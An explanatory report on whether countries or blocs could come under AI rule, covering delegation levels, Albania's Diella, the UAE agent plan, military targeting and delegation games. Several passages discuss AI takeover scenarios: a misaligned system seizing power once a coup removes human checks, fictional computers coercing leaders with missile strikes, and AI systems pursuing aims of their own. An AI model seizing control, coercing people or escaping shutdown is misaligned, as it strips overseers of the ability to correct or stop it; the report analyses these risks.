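# AI-ruled countries and blocs: whether they could emerge, and how rival AI systems would share or contest control

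## What would count as a country or bloc ruled by an AI?

An AI-ruled state is one whose human institutions can no longer, in practice, refuse, reverse or replace the decisions of an artificial intelligence (AI) system. No country is like this today, but governments keep giving AI new work, and Albania has given an AI system the title of minister. Novelists and philosophers have wondered for some seventy-five years what would happen if states handed over the rest of their work. States might well choose different systems, and the world could then contain several AI-ruled states, or several blocs of them. How these powers would share or contest control is a separate question from the more familiar one of whether a single AI might take over everything.

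In this report, delegation means giving an AI system a task or decision that an official or public body used to handle. The supplier is the company or state that builds the system, updates it and can withdraw it. An AI bloc is a group of states whose governments depend on the same AI system or the same supplier. A government can depend on a system without obeying it, so a bloc comes under AI rule only when its members can no longer refuse, reverse or replace the system they share.

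### Four degrees of delegation

A national budget shows the degrees of delegation well, because every state has one and most of what a state does depends on it.

At the lowest degree, the AI advises. It forecasts tax revenue, drafts several versions of the budget and estimates how each would affect debt and employment. Ministers choose one or reject them all, and the finance ministry still employs people who could redo the calculations.

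At the next level up, the AI carries out human decisions. Parliament adopts the budget, and the system pays pensions, releases money to hospitals and freezes spending that goes over budget. People set the goals, but the system already holds some power because results can depend heavily on how decisions are carried out.

At the next level up, the AI decides subject to a human veto. The system writes the budget, which takes effect unless parliament votes it down within, say, thirty days, so silence now counts as consent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, worry that people whose only job is to approve will lose interest and start rubber-stamping. They add that a system may not reliably identify which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. For example, it could list a cut to flood defences as a technical adjustment thousands of pages into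 the budget.

At the highest degree, the AI rules, even if parliament still votes on the budget. Parliament cannot refuse the budget, because nobody else can produce one in time and pensions would stop without one. It cannot reverse last year's budget, because the system has since tied loans, contracts and tax codes to it. And it cannot replace the system, because the officials who knew the work have left and no other product can read the state's records. All three conditions must hold. A parliament that could no longer write a budget without AI, but could switch to another supplier's system within a few months, would depend on AI but not be ruled by it.

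Engineers have long graded automation in this way. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the habit to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for remote-controlled undersea work. A recent scale, in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), starts with systems that may only observe, followed by systems that recommend and systems that act after a human approves. At the top are systems that act alone within set limits and may also pass part of their authority to other systems. Feng and colleagues grade by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A user in the observer role can read the activity logs, but the only control left is an emergency off-switch.

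Even the top level of that scale falls short of rule, because someone can still switch the system off. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such schemes, does include a level at which a system performs all tasks without oversight or control, but it repeats a 2025 judgement that no fully autonomous agents were yet in operation. A more basic problem is that Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision, which a developer makes separately from how capable the system is. Rule depends on what people are still able to do, and that can change without any developer deciding it.

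### Legal authority and actual control

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders have formal authority over a board of directors they hardly control, and a president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

Their model has a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) who must choose among projects. The principal puts effort into understanding the options and succeeds with probability E; the agent succeeds with probability e. A principal who understands the options picks her favourite, worth B to her. If she does not and the agent does, she accepts the agent's proposal, worth αB to her on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far their interests agree. Her expected payoff, after the cost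 g(E) of informing herself, is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

The agent therefore has real authority with probability (1 − E)·e, whatever the organisation's rules say about who decides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an AI system understands 95% of the choices in a budget. If the ministry understands 80% of them, the system controls 19%. If the ministry cuts staff until it understands only 5%, the system controls about 90%, without any change in the law. Rubber-stamping is sensible in this model, because an uninformed boss who overrules a well-informed subordinate will probably choose something worse. Budgeting also involves overload, urgent deadlines and several superiors who must all agree before they can intervene, which Aghion and Tirole list among the conditions that increase an agent's real authority.

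Still, the principal in Aghion and Tirole's model can always overrule the agent and merely prefers not to, so this remains the veto degree, however lopsided. The model assumes that rejecting every project does no harm, whereas a state with no budget at all is in serious trouble. It also leaves open how a principal who chooses not to overrule the agent could become unable to. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) offer an answer in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*. They treat government as the principal and AI as its agent, and ask whether people can understand the agent's decisions, undo the delegation and challenge the results. They argue that once AI has replaced human expertise, lost skills and sunk costs limit a government's ability to take the work back. This argument is theoretical, and their data don't test it. In their survey experiment in the United Kingdom, descriptions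 of efficient AI services raised people's trust in government and lowered their sense of control, which could fall even if their actual control stayed the same.

An AI system can also have legal authority without control. A law might name it as the state's budget authority while officials still decide the budget by choosing its inputs, editing its outputs and switching it off when they dislike the answer.

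The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside. A parliament that has passed the system's budget every year for twenty years may be content or helpless, and its voting record would look the same either way. The only real test is to reject a budget, draw one up by hand, or move a ministry to another system, and see whether the country still works.

Superior knowledge alone does not amount to rule. Caputo (2025) points out in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that administrative law has long dealt with agencies that know more than the legislatures that create them and the courts that oversee them, and that may drift from their original goals. The law limits when and what a legislature may delegate, and sets procedures the agency must follow. A legislature can abolish an agency it does not fully understand. Whether it could do the same to an AI system depends on the exits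 described above.

### Ruled by a machine, or through one

An AI system's principal is the person, group or state it is meant to serve. The system is aligned if it pursues what its principal intends, and misaligned otherwise. Wuttke and colleagues note that even a system with no intentions can diverge from its principal's goals because of skewed training data, errors in the model or a badly specified objective.

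Alignment does not determine whom an AI serves. *AI-enabled coups*, a report on how a small group might seize power with AI, notes that even dictators today need soldiers to use force and civil servants to run the government. If AI systems did that work, one person could govern a country without needing anyone who could refuse him. This would still be human rule as long as he could overrule the systems, replace them or shut them down, even though it would look exactly like AI rule to most citizens.

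He might not keep that ability for long. One forum commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that whoever took power this way would have to trust the AI and could not easily use people to check it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power for itself. The commenter gave no evidence, but the argument does seem to follow from the premise, because the people a dictator no longer needs are the same people who might have helped him shut the AI down.

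A foreign supplier raises a similar problem. If a finance ministry cannot manage without a system that a company abroad can rewrite overnight, control belongs to the company, or to whichever government can give it orders. The country has become a client state controlled through the AI.

An aligned AI can still rule a country. If a system does exactly what the citizens want, year after year, but they would have no way of stopping it if that changed, their state is AI-ruled by the definition above.

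### One power or several

A world is unipolar when one power can dictate to the rest. It is multipolar when several powers, human or AI, have comparable strength and none can dictate to the others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) gave the unipolar case its usual name. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, so a singleton need not be a machine or a tyranny. Applied to one country, the same two abilities are a fair test of whether an AI rules it. An AI that nobody could remove from running the weather service would fail this test because it would not control the country's major features.

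*Multipolar Scenarios*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, defines a multipolar scenario as any in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation (Wu, 2022), is stricter about what makes AI systems rivals. They must have different goals, each must hold only part of the power, and none may be able to destroy or control another. A hundred copies of one system running a hundred finance ministries would not be rivals, because they would have the same goals. The last condition fails once any system gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals.

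The term "multipolar" is used for three different kinds of world. In the first, human governments stay in charge and use AI as a very powerful tool, so their rivalries are the same as today's but pursued with better technology. In the second, AI systems make most of the decisions, and each faithfully serves its own state. Conflicts still come from the states' competing interests, so two perfectly aligned systems can end up at war because their countries want the same strait. Whether states in the second world are AI-ruled depends on whether they could still dismiss their systems. In the third, the AI systems have aims of their own, and the sides need not follow national borders, since a system might have more to gain from its counterpart abroad than from the people it governs.

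Some AI systems could serve their own states while rival systems do not. *The Polarity Problem*, a draft essay, imagines that each new AI has a one-in-ten chance of sharing humanity's values. If each of four rival systems independently had the same chance of serving its own state, all four would be loyal in one case in 10,000, none would be in about 66% of cases, and there would be a mix in the remaining 34% or so. The one-in-ten figure is illustrative, not an estimate, and independence is doubtful where developers copy each other's methods. But all the systems will be loyal only if every developer succeeds, and that gets harder with each system added.

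### Where the idea comes from

Several ruling machines appeared first in fiction. "The Evitable Conflict", the last story in Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), divides the Earth into four regions, each with a Machine that plans its economy. The human head of the Eastern Region, which has 1.7 billion people, calls his job largely a sinecure. His colleague in the Tropics is sure that people could manage without their Machine, but he still follows its instructions.

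The Machines have no means of enforcing their instructions. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, suspects that an anti-Machine society is ignoring them and plans to outlaw it. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin tells him this is unnecessary because the Machines treat each act of disobedience as data and allow for it in the next instruction, so an executive who departs from that instruction still produces the result the Machine wanted. People who threaten the Machines are eased out of their factories and posts through what look like errors. She predicts that Byerley's own plan would repeatedly run into trouble too. If she is right, people can't effectively refuse or reverse the Machines' decisions, or replace the Machines. Yet these Machines would rank near the bottom of the engineers' scales, because formally they only recommend. Calvin admits that she is guessing, and the story never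 confirms her account.

Asimov's four regional Machines all work for humanity as a whole and rely on each other's results, so they are not rivals. Bostrom's note allows for a singleton made up of separate agents that have converged on the same values, which arguably describes Asimov's Earth.

In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), an American president, with some relief, gives a computer irreversible control of the nuclear arsenal, then learns that the Soviet Union has built one too. The two computers ask to be linked. When the alarmed leaders cut the link, each computer fires a missile at the other's country and refuses to intercept the incoming one until the link is restored. The leaders give in, and Colossus later announces that it controls the world. Each state thought it had built a loyal servant, but the computers' cooperation turned a multipolar world into a unipolar one.

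Bostrom's note, published in a philosophy journal in 2006, brought the unipolar outcome from fiction into academic discussion. He thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, citing the long progression from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. He also thought that surveillance and other security technologies might make a singleton permanent. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses the alternative in a chapter called "Multipolar scenarios", which covers wages, unemployment, capital, population growth and whether a singleton might still form later.

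## How much governing do AI systems do today?

In the publicly known cases, AI systems advise officials or carry out tasks officials set. Albania and the United Arab Emirates make the boldest claims. Neither is known to let an AI system's decisions take effect automatically if nobody objects, though both have used language that suggests it. The gap between language and practice is widest in Albania.

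### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online services portal. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with Microsoft, using language models from OpenAI. People typed in questions and the chatbot directed them to the right service. By mid-2025 it had helped them obtain more than 36,000 documents, which the portal's older software still produced.

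In September 2025 Edi Rama, who had just won a fourth term as Albania's prime minister, announced that Diella would join his cabinet and take on public procurement, the state's buying of goods and works. The European Union, which Albania hopes to join by 2030, had repeatedly complained of corruption in procurement. According to IntelliNews' *Albania names world's first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*, Rama said that procurement decisions would pass to Diella gradually and that this would remove the opportunities for bribery. Taken literally, the plan would put Diella at the veto degree or above, since Diella would choose who wins a contract and officials could at most object.

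Rama has also described a much smaller role for Diella. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, which relays a report from the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes him as saying that the government does not give Diella the responsibility of governing or taking final decisions. In this account, Diella's job is to advise by processing data and supplying answers quickly. The two descriptions are consistent only if "transferring decisions" means that an official still makes them.

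The legal documents support the more modest account of Diella's role. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama by decree 331 on 12 September 2025 and the cabinet by decree 333 on 15 September. Radio Nacional (2026) reports that the disputed clauses made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, and gave Diella no power of its own.

On 18 September Rama played parliament a video in which an avatar in traditional dress gave a speech. The script included the line "I may not be human, but I am constitutional" (DW) and a promise that Diella was there to help people, not replace them (DW; Semini, 2025, *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament*). Opposition members shouted and banged on their desks, and the debate on the new government's programme ended after 25 minutes.

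On 16 December 2025 Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors announced the findings of an investigation into rigged tenders at AKSHI, the agency that developed Diella, and its director and her deputy went under house arrest, Tirana Times reported. Prosecutors allege that the pair steered contracts to a criminal group and took kickbacks, some of it cash hidden in wine boxes. They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop appeals against AKSHI tenders. Authorities ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets. Prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused by August 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which draws on work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The contract for Diella was not among the suspect tenders.

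Diella appears to have decided nothing in procurement so far. *Diella's creators accused of corruption*, a New York Times article by Jakes from January 2026, reported that in practice Diella helped citizens apply for services online, and that it would "soon" be able to summarise tender applications and assess which bidder was best qualified. In August IntelliNews still described the tender work in the future tense and added that the government had not fully explained how it would operate. No known public record names a contract Diella awarded or a bidder it excluded.

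Jakes cites one claim to the contrary, a December 2025 analysis from the German Council on Foreign Relations that credited the AI minister with making the government's procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to believe, because the tool still could not summarise a bid the following January. Its announcement might have made officials more careful, but nobody has shown that. Jakes herself writes that Diella's effect on corruption cannot be measured.

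### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine lawmakers from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the clauses on Diella. They argued that the president had created a new kind of ministry and given the prime minister responsibilities that appear in neither the constitution nor the law. The court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, leaving the decrees in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The court published its reasons on 9 November.

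Those reasons are mostly about admissibility, and the court declined to examine the merits, as 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën"* (2026) explains. The lawmakers had used a procedure for reviewing general rules, but the court held that a clause addressed to one named prime minister is not a general rule. The complaint that the president had intruded on other institutions' powers belonged to a different procedure, which a fifth of parliament can start only if one of its own powers is at stake. The court also saw no appointment to review, because the decrees had never made Diella a member of the cabinet.

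The court nevertheless described Diella, in passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), as an AI program with no legal capacity, no ability to act independently and no rights of its own. The rules on who may be a minister do not apply to it. It also lacks the staff, assets and separate liability that would make it a ministry.

The judges then went beyond the case and wrote that a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace powers that the constitution and the law give to public bodies. Responsibility stays with the official who holds the power. Radio Nacional lists further conditions for using AI in public administration, including a clear legal basis, human oversight, protection against bias and a way to suspend a system whose data may have been tampered with. The court did not check whether Diella met any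 of these conditions.

Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They thought the court should have decided the merits because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility. They also argued that presenting software as a minister conflicts with the law on how the government is organised, whatever its value as publicity. Another judge agreed with the outcome but thought the first ground was enough. He warned that the majority's ruling on claims the lawmakers had not brought might make those claims harder for anyone to bring later.

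The ruling strongly addresses what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, but does much less about real authority. Suppose Diella started ranking bids and a procurement officer always approved the top one without reading the rest. The officer would still hold the power and carry the blame, so nothing would have been transferred in the court's sense, but Diella would in effect be choosing the winners. Only the conditions on oversight and suspension address that problem, and they will matter when someone brings a case about a real tender. For now, Diella has the lowest degree of delegation despite its senior title.

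### Half a government on agents

The cabinet of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a far larger plan on 23 April 2026. Within two years, AI agents, which pursue a goal through several steps with limited supervision, would deliver half of government services. Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister and ruler of Dubai, wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" and called it an "executive partner". The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI* also reports that Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president, oversees the plan and that Mohammad Al Gergawi, the minister of cabinet affairs, leads its task force. It reports that ministries will adopt the agents in phases, after performance assessments.

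Al Gergawi gave the details on 20 May to more than 400 senior officials. According to the state news agency WAM (2026), the target covers half of the federal government's "sectors, services, and operations", and the work has five parts: training, technology and data, internal operations, strategy, and public services. The internal operations include human resources, finance, procurement and audit. All 80,000 federal employees are to become experts in agentic AI and together produce as much as 800,000 people. The plan also calls for making complex decisions ten times as fast, with a "100 per cent improvement" in their accuracy and quality.

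On 25 November the cabinet approved a full strategy and a shared platform, FedAI, through which government bodies will obtain models and share what they build. Two days later it named the first 17 partners, some Emirati and some foreign. According to *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026), the strategy's targets are to cut the time needed to complete government operations and draw up strategies by at least 50%, improve the quality and accuracy of outputs by 90%, and run at least 90% of the agentic systems on secure government infrastructure.

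Some of these numbers are hard to interpret. Halving the time makes work twice as fast, well short of the tenfold gain promised in May, although the May figure covered only complex decisions. The accuracy targets are odder, because a department that already gets more than half of its decisions right cannot double its accuracy without exceeding 100%. The planners may mean that errors should fall by 90%, which is possible but is a different target. Without a definition and a starting figure, nobody outside the government will be able to tell whether it has succeeded.

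The headline target of 50% also doesn't show how much judgement officials would hand over to AI. Suppose a ministry offers 100 services, 50 of which are simple renewals of licences and permits. It could meet the target by handing only the renewals to agents, leaving every difficult judgement with officials. It would report the same 50% if it handed over 50 services that included asylum claims and the closing of unsafe factories. Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer at Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations* that the goal is achievable if it means services that AI assists, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thought questions of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Manish Ranjan, an analyst at the research firm IDC, expected redesigning workflows and policies to be the hardest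 part and to take several years.

Al Gergawi said that AI frees people and does not replace them, and he compared an agent to an extra team member who does assigned tasks exactly as you want. That describes the second degree, where people set the goals and the system carries them out. Sheikh Mohammed's word "decides" suggests a higher degree. None of the announcements in April, May or November, as reported, lists the decisions that only a person may take. Ranjan recommended such a list, separating decisions that can be fully automated from those that need human review and those that people must lead.

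The staffing target makes the absence of a list more worrying. If checking work takes a fifth as long as doing it, checking the output of 800,000 people would need 160,000 full-time checkers, twice the entire federal workforce. (The one-fifth figure is my guess, meant to be generous, and the plan doesn't depend on it.) Most of the work would therefore go through unread or with only spot checks. That is fine for permit renewals, but internal audit is also among the operations to be converted. If agents both make the payments and audit them, the people in charge will learn about errors mainly from other agents.

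Officials also have incentives to use AI. Sheikh Mohammed said that the government would measure performance by speed of adoption as well as by quality, and AI training will count towards promotions and appointments. An official who leaves a decision to a person, perhaps for good reasons, may seem slow to adopt AI.

The UAE's use of AI is much more modest so far. In May, Al Gergawi's ministry was running about 140 AI assistants, but he did not say what they were allowed to decide. Mira, an AI assistant for people using government services, is due in March 2027, and the two-year period ends in April 2028. So the UAE is at the second degree in some offices and plans much more of it, but there is no public evidence that it has gone higher.

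### Advisers and chief executives

Bulgaria's experiment is closer to a demonstration. At Webit 2026, a technology conference in Sofia, the innovation minister, Ivan Vassilev, asked a humanoid robot called Robert to become his adviser, and it accepted. Robert was the first member of an informal council made up only of AI systems, and the ministry said it would invite more. BNT News' *Ivan Vasilev hired an advisor who never sleeps and never lobbies* (2026) reports that the council cannot make decisions and that the minister promised to set the direction himself. The council's role is the lowest degree of governing, and a weak form of it. A finance ministry that relies on an AI forecast to plan its borrowing has given that system more influence than Robert has.

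In Argentina, a proposal under President Javier Milei would let AI systems run companies. In an Irish Times opinion column, *Argentina's AI chief executives are a scary thought*, O'Connell (2026) wondered whether anyone would notice the difference. The proposal was still under debate in June 2026, and a company is not a state, but the idea bears on the Albanian ruling. The court could dismiss Diella as a tool partly because it lacks the legal personality that a company has. If an AI system could lawfully run a company without a human director, it could own property, sign contracts and bid for government work through that company, and it would be much harder to settle who answers for its decisions than it was in Albania.

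### Choosing targets in war

Armed forces have gone further than civilian ministries in letting AI shape irreversible decisions. The United States began Project Maven in 2017 to identify objects in drone footage. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, combines images and other sensor data, marks possible targets on a map and helps staff send them to units that might strike.

In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that such software helped to identify targets for American air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. She said that a person checked the result at every step. Her command had also tried a system that recommended the order of attack and the best weapon, but it frequently fell short of human planners. By her account, Maven was an adviser, at the lowest degree.

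But advice at this speed changes the job of the person who receives it. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that about 20 people in an American army corps using Maven could match a targeting staff of some 2,000 in the Iraq war. Each of those 20 must approve or reject many more targets than their predecessors did, most of which they did not find themselves.

In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly a tenth of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts examine each target independently.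 If the officers' account is right, Lavender was formally an adviser but in practice came close to the veto degree, since a name on the list led to a strike unless an officer stopped it.

American policy allows AI systems to do more than advise. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but this doesn't require a person to approve each shot. The accounts of Maven and Lavender are from 2024, and practice may well have changed since.

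### Seeing who really decides

Where a case belongs among the four degrees depends on how often officials overrule the system and whether they would notice if it were wrong. Titles, decrees and percentages are easy to find, but those facts are much harder to learn.

If Diella begins to rank bids and officers choose the top-ranked bid 98 times out of 100, that figure alone would not show whether they were still checking. An auditor could find out by adding test cases in which the top-ranked bid has an obvious disqualifying defect. Officers who catch nearly all of these are still in control, even if they rarely disagree with the system, but if they catch few, the system is in effect making the decisions. Neither Albania nor the UAE is known to have published override rates or run a test like this.

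Even a good audit may show only that the official no longer makes the decision, not who or what does. The Albanian government says that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but AKSHI controls the system, and Jakes reports the worry that someone could program it to ignore certain evidence of corruption. A losing bidder could not tell a ranking rigged by an insider from one the system produced without interference. In Albania, insider rigging seems to me the more urgent danger, given what prosecutors allege about the agency.

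Estonia plans to tackle part of the problem. In June 2026 its government announced that it would create digital identities for AI agents so that it could track their decisions. *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities* (Aldane, 2026) describes this as probably a world first. If the plan works, an investigator could trace a refused permit to a particular agent, and perhaps to the office that deployed it, but would still have to ask whether anyone in that office had the time and knowledge to reject the agent's answer.

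## How could a state pass from using AI to being ruled by it?

An official who has no time to check an AI system's answers has lost real authority over her work, but her ministry can still hire more people or buy a different system. AI rule begins when the state can do neither without a breakdown in pensions, borrowing or defence. A state could come under AI rule in four ways. Governments under pressure from rivals might hand over one task after another until they could not take the work back. A public or a ruler might deliberately put an AI in charge. A small group might seize the state with the help of AI and then lose control of it. Or a misaligned system might gain so much influence over officials that nobody could refuse it. No state has yet come under AI rule in any of these ways, so the case for each rests on history, surveys and argument.

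### Competitive delegation

Suppose a finance ministry takes two days to check an AI system's proposals for government borrowing. The delay does little harm while every other country is equally slow. Once a rival acts on market news within minutes, the delay costs money, so the ministry checks only the largest transactions, and later only a sample. Officials with little left to check move to other jobs, and the ministry does not replace them. If a tenth of them leave every year, about a third remain after ten years. Each step saves money, and all of this happens without a change in the law. A minister who then wants to restore human review has to find someone to train recruits while the government continues to borrow.

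In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues expect several pressures to push states toward rule by AI. Rival states gain military and economic advantages by delegating to AI, and AI systems cost less than officials. Systems that the government can control also don't take bribes or build their own power bases. Human skills may disappear even before AI can do the job, because people stop training for work they expect to lose.

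Good performance makes the problem worse. Wuttke and colleagues call this "failure by success", in which early gains in efficiency hide a growing loss of control. A treasury that has gone eight years without a serious AI error will struggle to justify paying 500 people to repeat the system's calculations, but without those people it can't go back to doing the work itself.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues think that states may serve their citizens less because of voting than because they need workers to tax, soldiers to fight, and officials to run things, all of whom can refuse. Following the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, they argue that this need pushed states to become more inclusive. A state that wanted a skilled workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights.

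AI could remove a government's need for its citizens' cooperation. If AI companies produced most of the country's income, tax revenue would come largely from them and much less from wages. Automated police and armed forces would have no relatives among protesters, so they would lack one reason human forces have to refuse orders. Elections could continue, but a government that ignored the result would have less to fear from strikes, tax revolts or mutinies. Taxing AI profits to pay everyone an income might keep people comfortable, but it would give the government leverage over them without restoring their influence.

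The historical evidence for this comes from rentier states, which live off oil or other external income. Kulveit and colleagues cite these states as examples of governments that need their citizens less and so are less accountable to them. Norway is one exception. It was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them, at least for some decades.

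This argument doesn't fully explain how AI rule could emerge. Oil gives the rulers of a rentier state more power over their citizens, and an AI that freed a government from relying on its people would, by itself, also produce a stronger human government. AI would rule only if the government also came to depend on the system too heavily to dismiss it. Citizens' loss of leverage could make that more likely, because they could no longer force the government to keep its human staff and spare suppliers, though it might still choose to do so.

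*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of two accounts of gradual disempowerment, including this one, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption matters a good deal to whether humanity as a whole could lose control of its economy and culture, but a single state could get stuck under AI rule with much less progress. If AI systems had already replaced the people who ran its treasury and army, a later halt in AI progress would not put those people back in charge.

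### The delegation game

A simple game shows why two states might both delegate more than either wants to. Each state either keeps human approval for its most important decisions or hands those decisions to an AI system outright. The payoffs are invented, higher numbers are better, and each cell gives State A's payoff first.

| | B keeps human approval | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
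| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. If B keeps human approval, A gets 4 by delegating and 3 by keeping human approval too. If B delegates, A gets 2 by delegating and 1 by keeping human approval. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both kept human approval.

Suppose that a delegated system has a probability q of turning on its own state, in which case the state loses 20. Delegating then brings A 4 − 20q on average if the rival keeps human approval, and 2 − 20q if it doesn't. Either way, A gains 1 by delegating and loses 20q on average, so it does better by delegating only if q is below 5%. Above 5%, keeping human approval is better whatever the rival does, so both states keep it without a treaty.

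Leaders act on their estimate of the risk, which can be wrong. Suppose that both governments put q at 2% when it is really 10%. Each expects that if its rival delegates, it will get 1.6 by delegating too and 1 by holding back, so both delegate. Their true average payoff is 0. If both had known the real risk, they would have kept human approval and received 3 each.

It doesn't help much if only one state knows the true risk. Suppose A's leaders correctly believe the risk is 10%, while B's believe it is 2%. A holds back and gets 1, while B delegates and gets 2 on average (4, minus a tenth of 20). B would have done better if both had held back, but it still does better than A. Nine times out of ten, nothing goes wrong and B gets the full 4, which A's opposition party would surely notice.

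Experience would correct the mistake slowly. If q is the risk over ten years, spread evenly, the chance of getting through the first five years without trouble is about 95% for a system with a 10% risk and 99% for one with a 2% risk. After five years without trouble, leaders who initially thought they were equally likely to have either system should still see a 49% chance that they have the riskier one. They would probably feel much more reassured than the evidence justifies.

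The 5% threshold also depends on how bad it is to be left behind. Suppose that a state which keeps human approval while its rival delegates gets −1 instead of 1, perhaps because it would lose a war. Before accounting for the risk, delegating then gains a state 3 if its rival has delegated and 1 if it hasn't. When the risk is between 5% and 15%, each state does best by matching the other's choice. At a risk of 10%, the states get 3 each if both hold back and 0 each if both delegate. Both outcomes are stable because neither state would gain by switching alone.

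*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would be a trust dilemma. In the paper's example, two states that hold back get a payoff of 10 each, and two that race get 1 each. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one it leaves behind gets 0. The paper also shows how fear could still start the race. An American government might see a 10% chance of losing control of its own system, but a 20% chance that China would build one if the United States didn't. If it considered a Chinese lead as bad as losing control, it would go ahead.

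They propose verification, since neither state has a reason to race if it can see that the other isn't racing. They draw on research finding that arms control works best when inspectors can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology isn't used throughout the rest of the state. They think a superintelligence project would meet both conditions. Delegation to AI inside a government would meet neither. The same software might draft a budget for a minister to study or to sign unread, and an inspector would have to watch the minister at work to find out which was happening.

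### Open choice

A country could also choose an AI ruler openly because its people had lost patience with politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reported that a quarter of Europeans surveyed would rather have AI than politicians make policy decisions. Support in recent surveys ranges from about 4% to 41%, and much of the difference comes from how the question is worded.

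The 41% comes from Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power*, a survey of 1,496 likely American voters, all aged 18 to 39, in the autumn of 2025. Respondents considered a proposal to take power away from most human lawmakers and give an advanced AI system authority over most public policy decisions. 21% strongly supported it, while 49% opposed it, including 35% who strongly opposed it. 35% would also let an AI control the world's largest militaries, though that question gave reducing war deaths as the purpose. The Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, sponsored the poll and called the results an "incredibly dangerous trajectory".

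Adults of all ages in Britain were much less supportive. In *Democracy by algorithm?*, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025) analysed answers collected in November 2024 from 990 people in the United Kingdom and 2,117 in Japan. Respondents rated their support for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" from 1 (no support at all) to 5 (complete support). The British average was 1.40, with nearly four in five choosing the lowest score, and the Japanese average was 2.21. People in both countries preferred AI that helped parliamentarians to decide, but average support for that was also below the midpoint. The word "robots" may have put some people off, and the item mentioned no benefit.

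The Global Dialogues, a series of international surveys, suggest that many people who think an AI would govern better still don't want it to. In the ninth round, the Collective Intelligence Project questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of these, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. But when asked how they would most like community decisions handled, only 3.7% chose an AI deciding for them. About half wanted an AI to help them understand the issues while they decided. Asked to assume that AI would be more accurate, 65.8% still said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. The 3.7% is more striking because the sample was young, urban and online, and one would expect such people to be relatively keen on AI.

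*Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults from July 2026, found that Americans make a similar distinction. Although 72% had used a major AI tool, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision, without human supervision, on hiring, loans, college admission, parole or priority for medical treatment.

The evidence is mixed on whether distrust of politicians drives people towards AI. In Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, 58% of respondents trusted AI chatbots more than elected representatives. But Pickering and colleagues found that people in Japan who trusted the government more were slightly more willing to let AI make decisions in place of politicians. In Britain, trust in government made no clear difference. Perhaps people who distrust their government also distrust any AI system it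 would buy.

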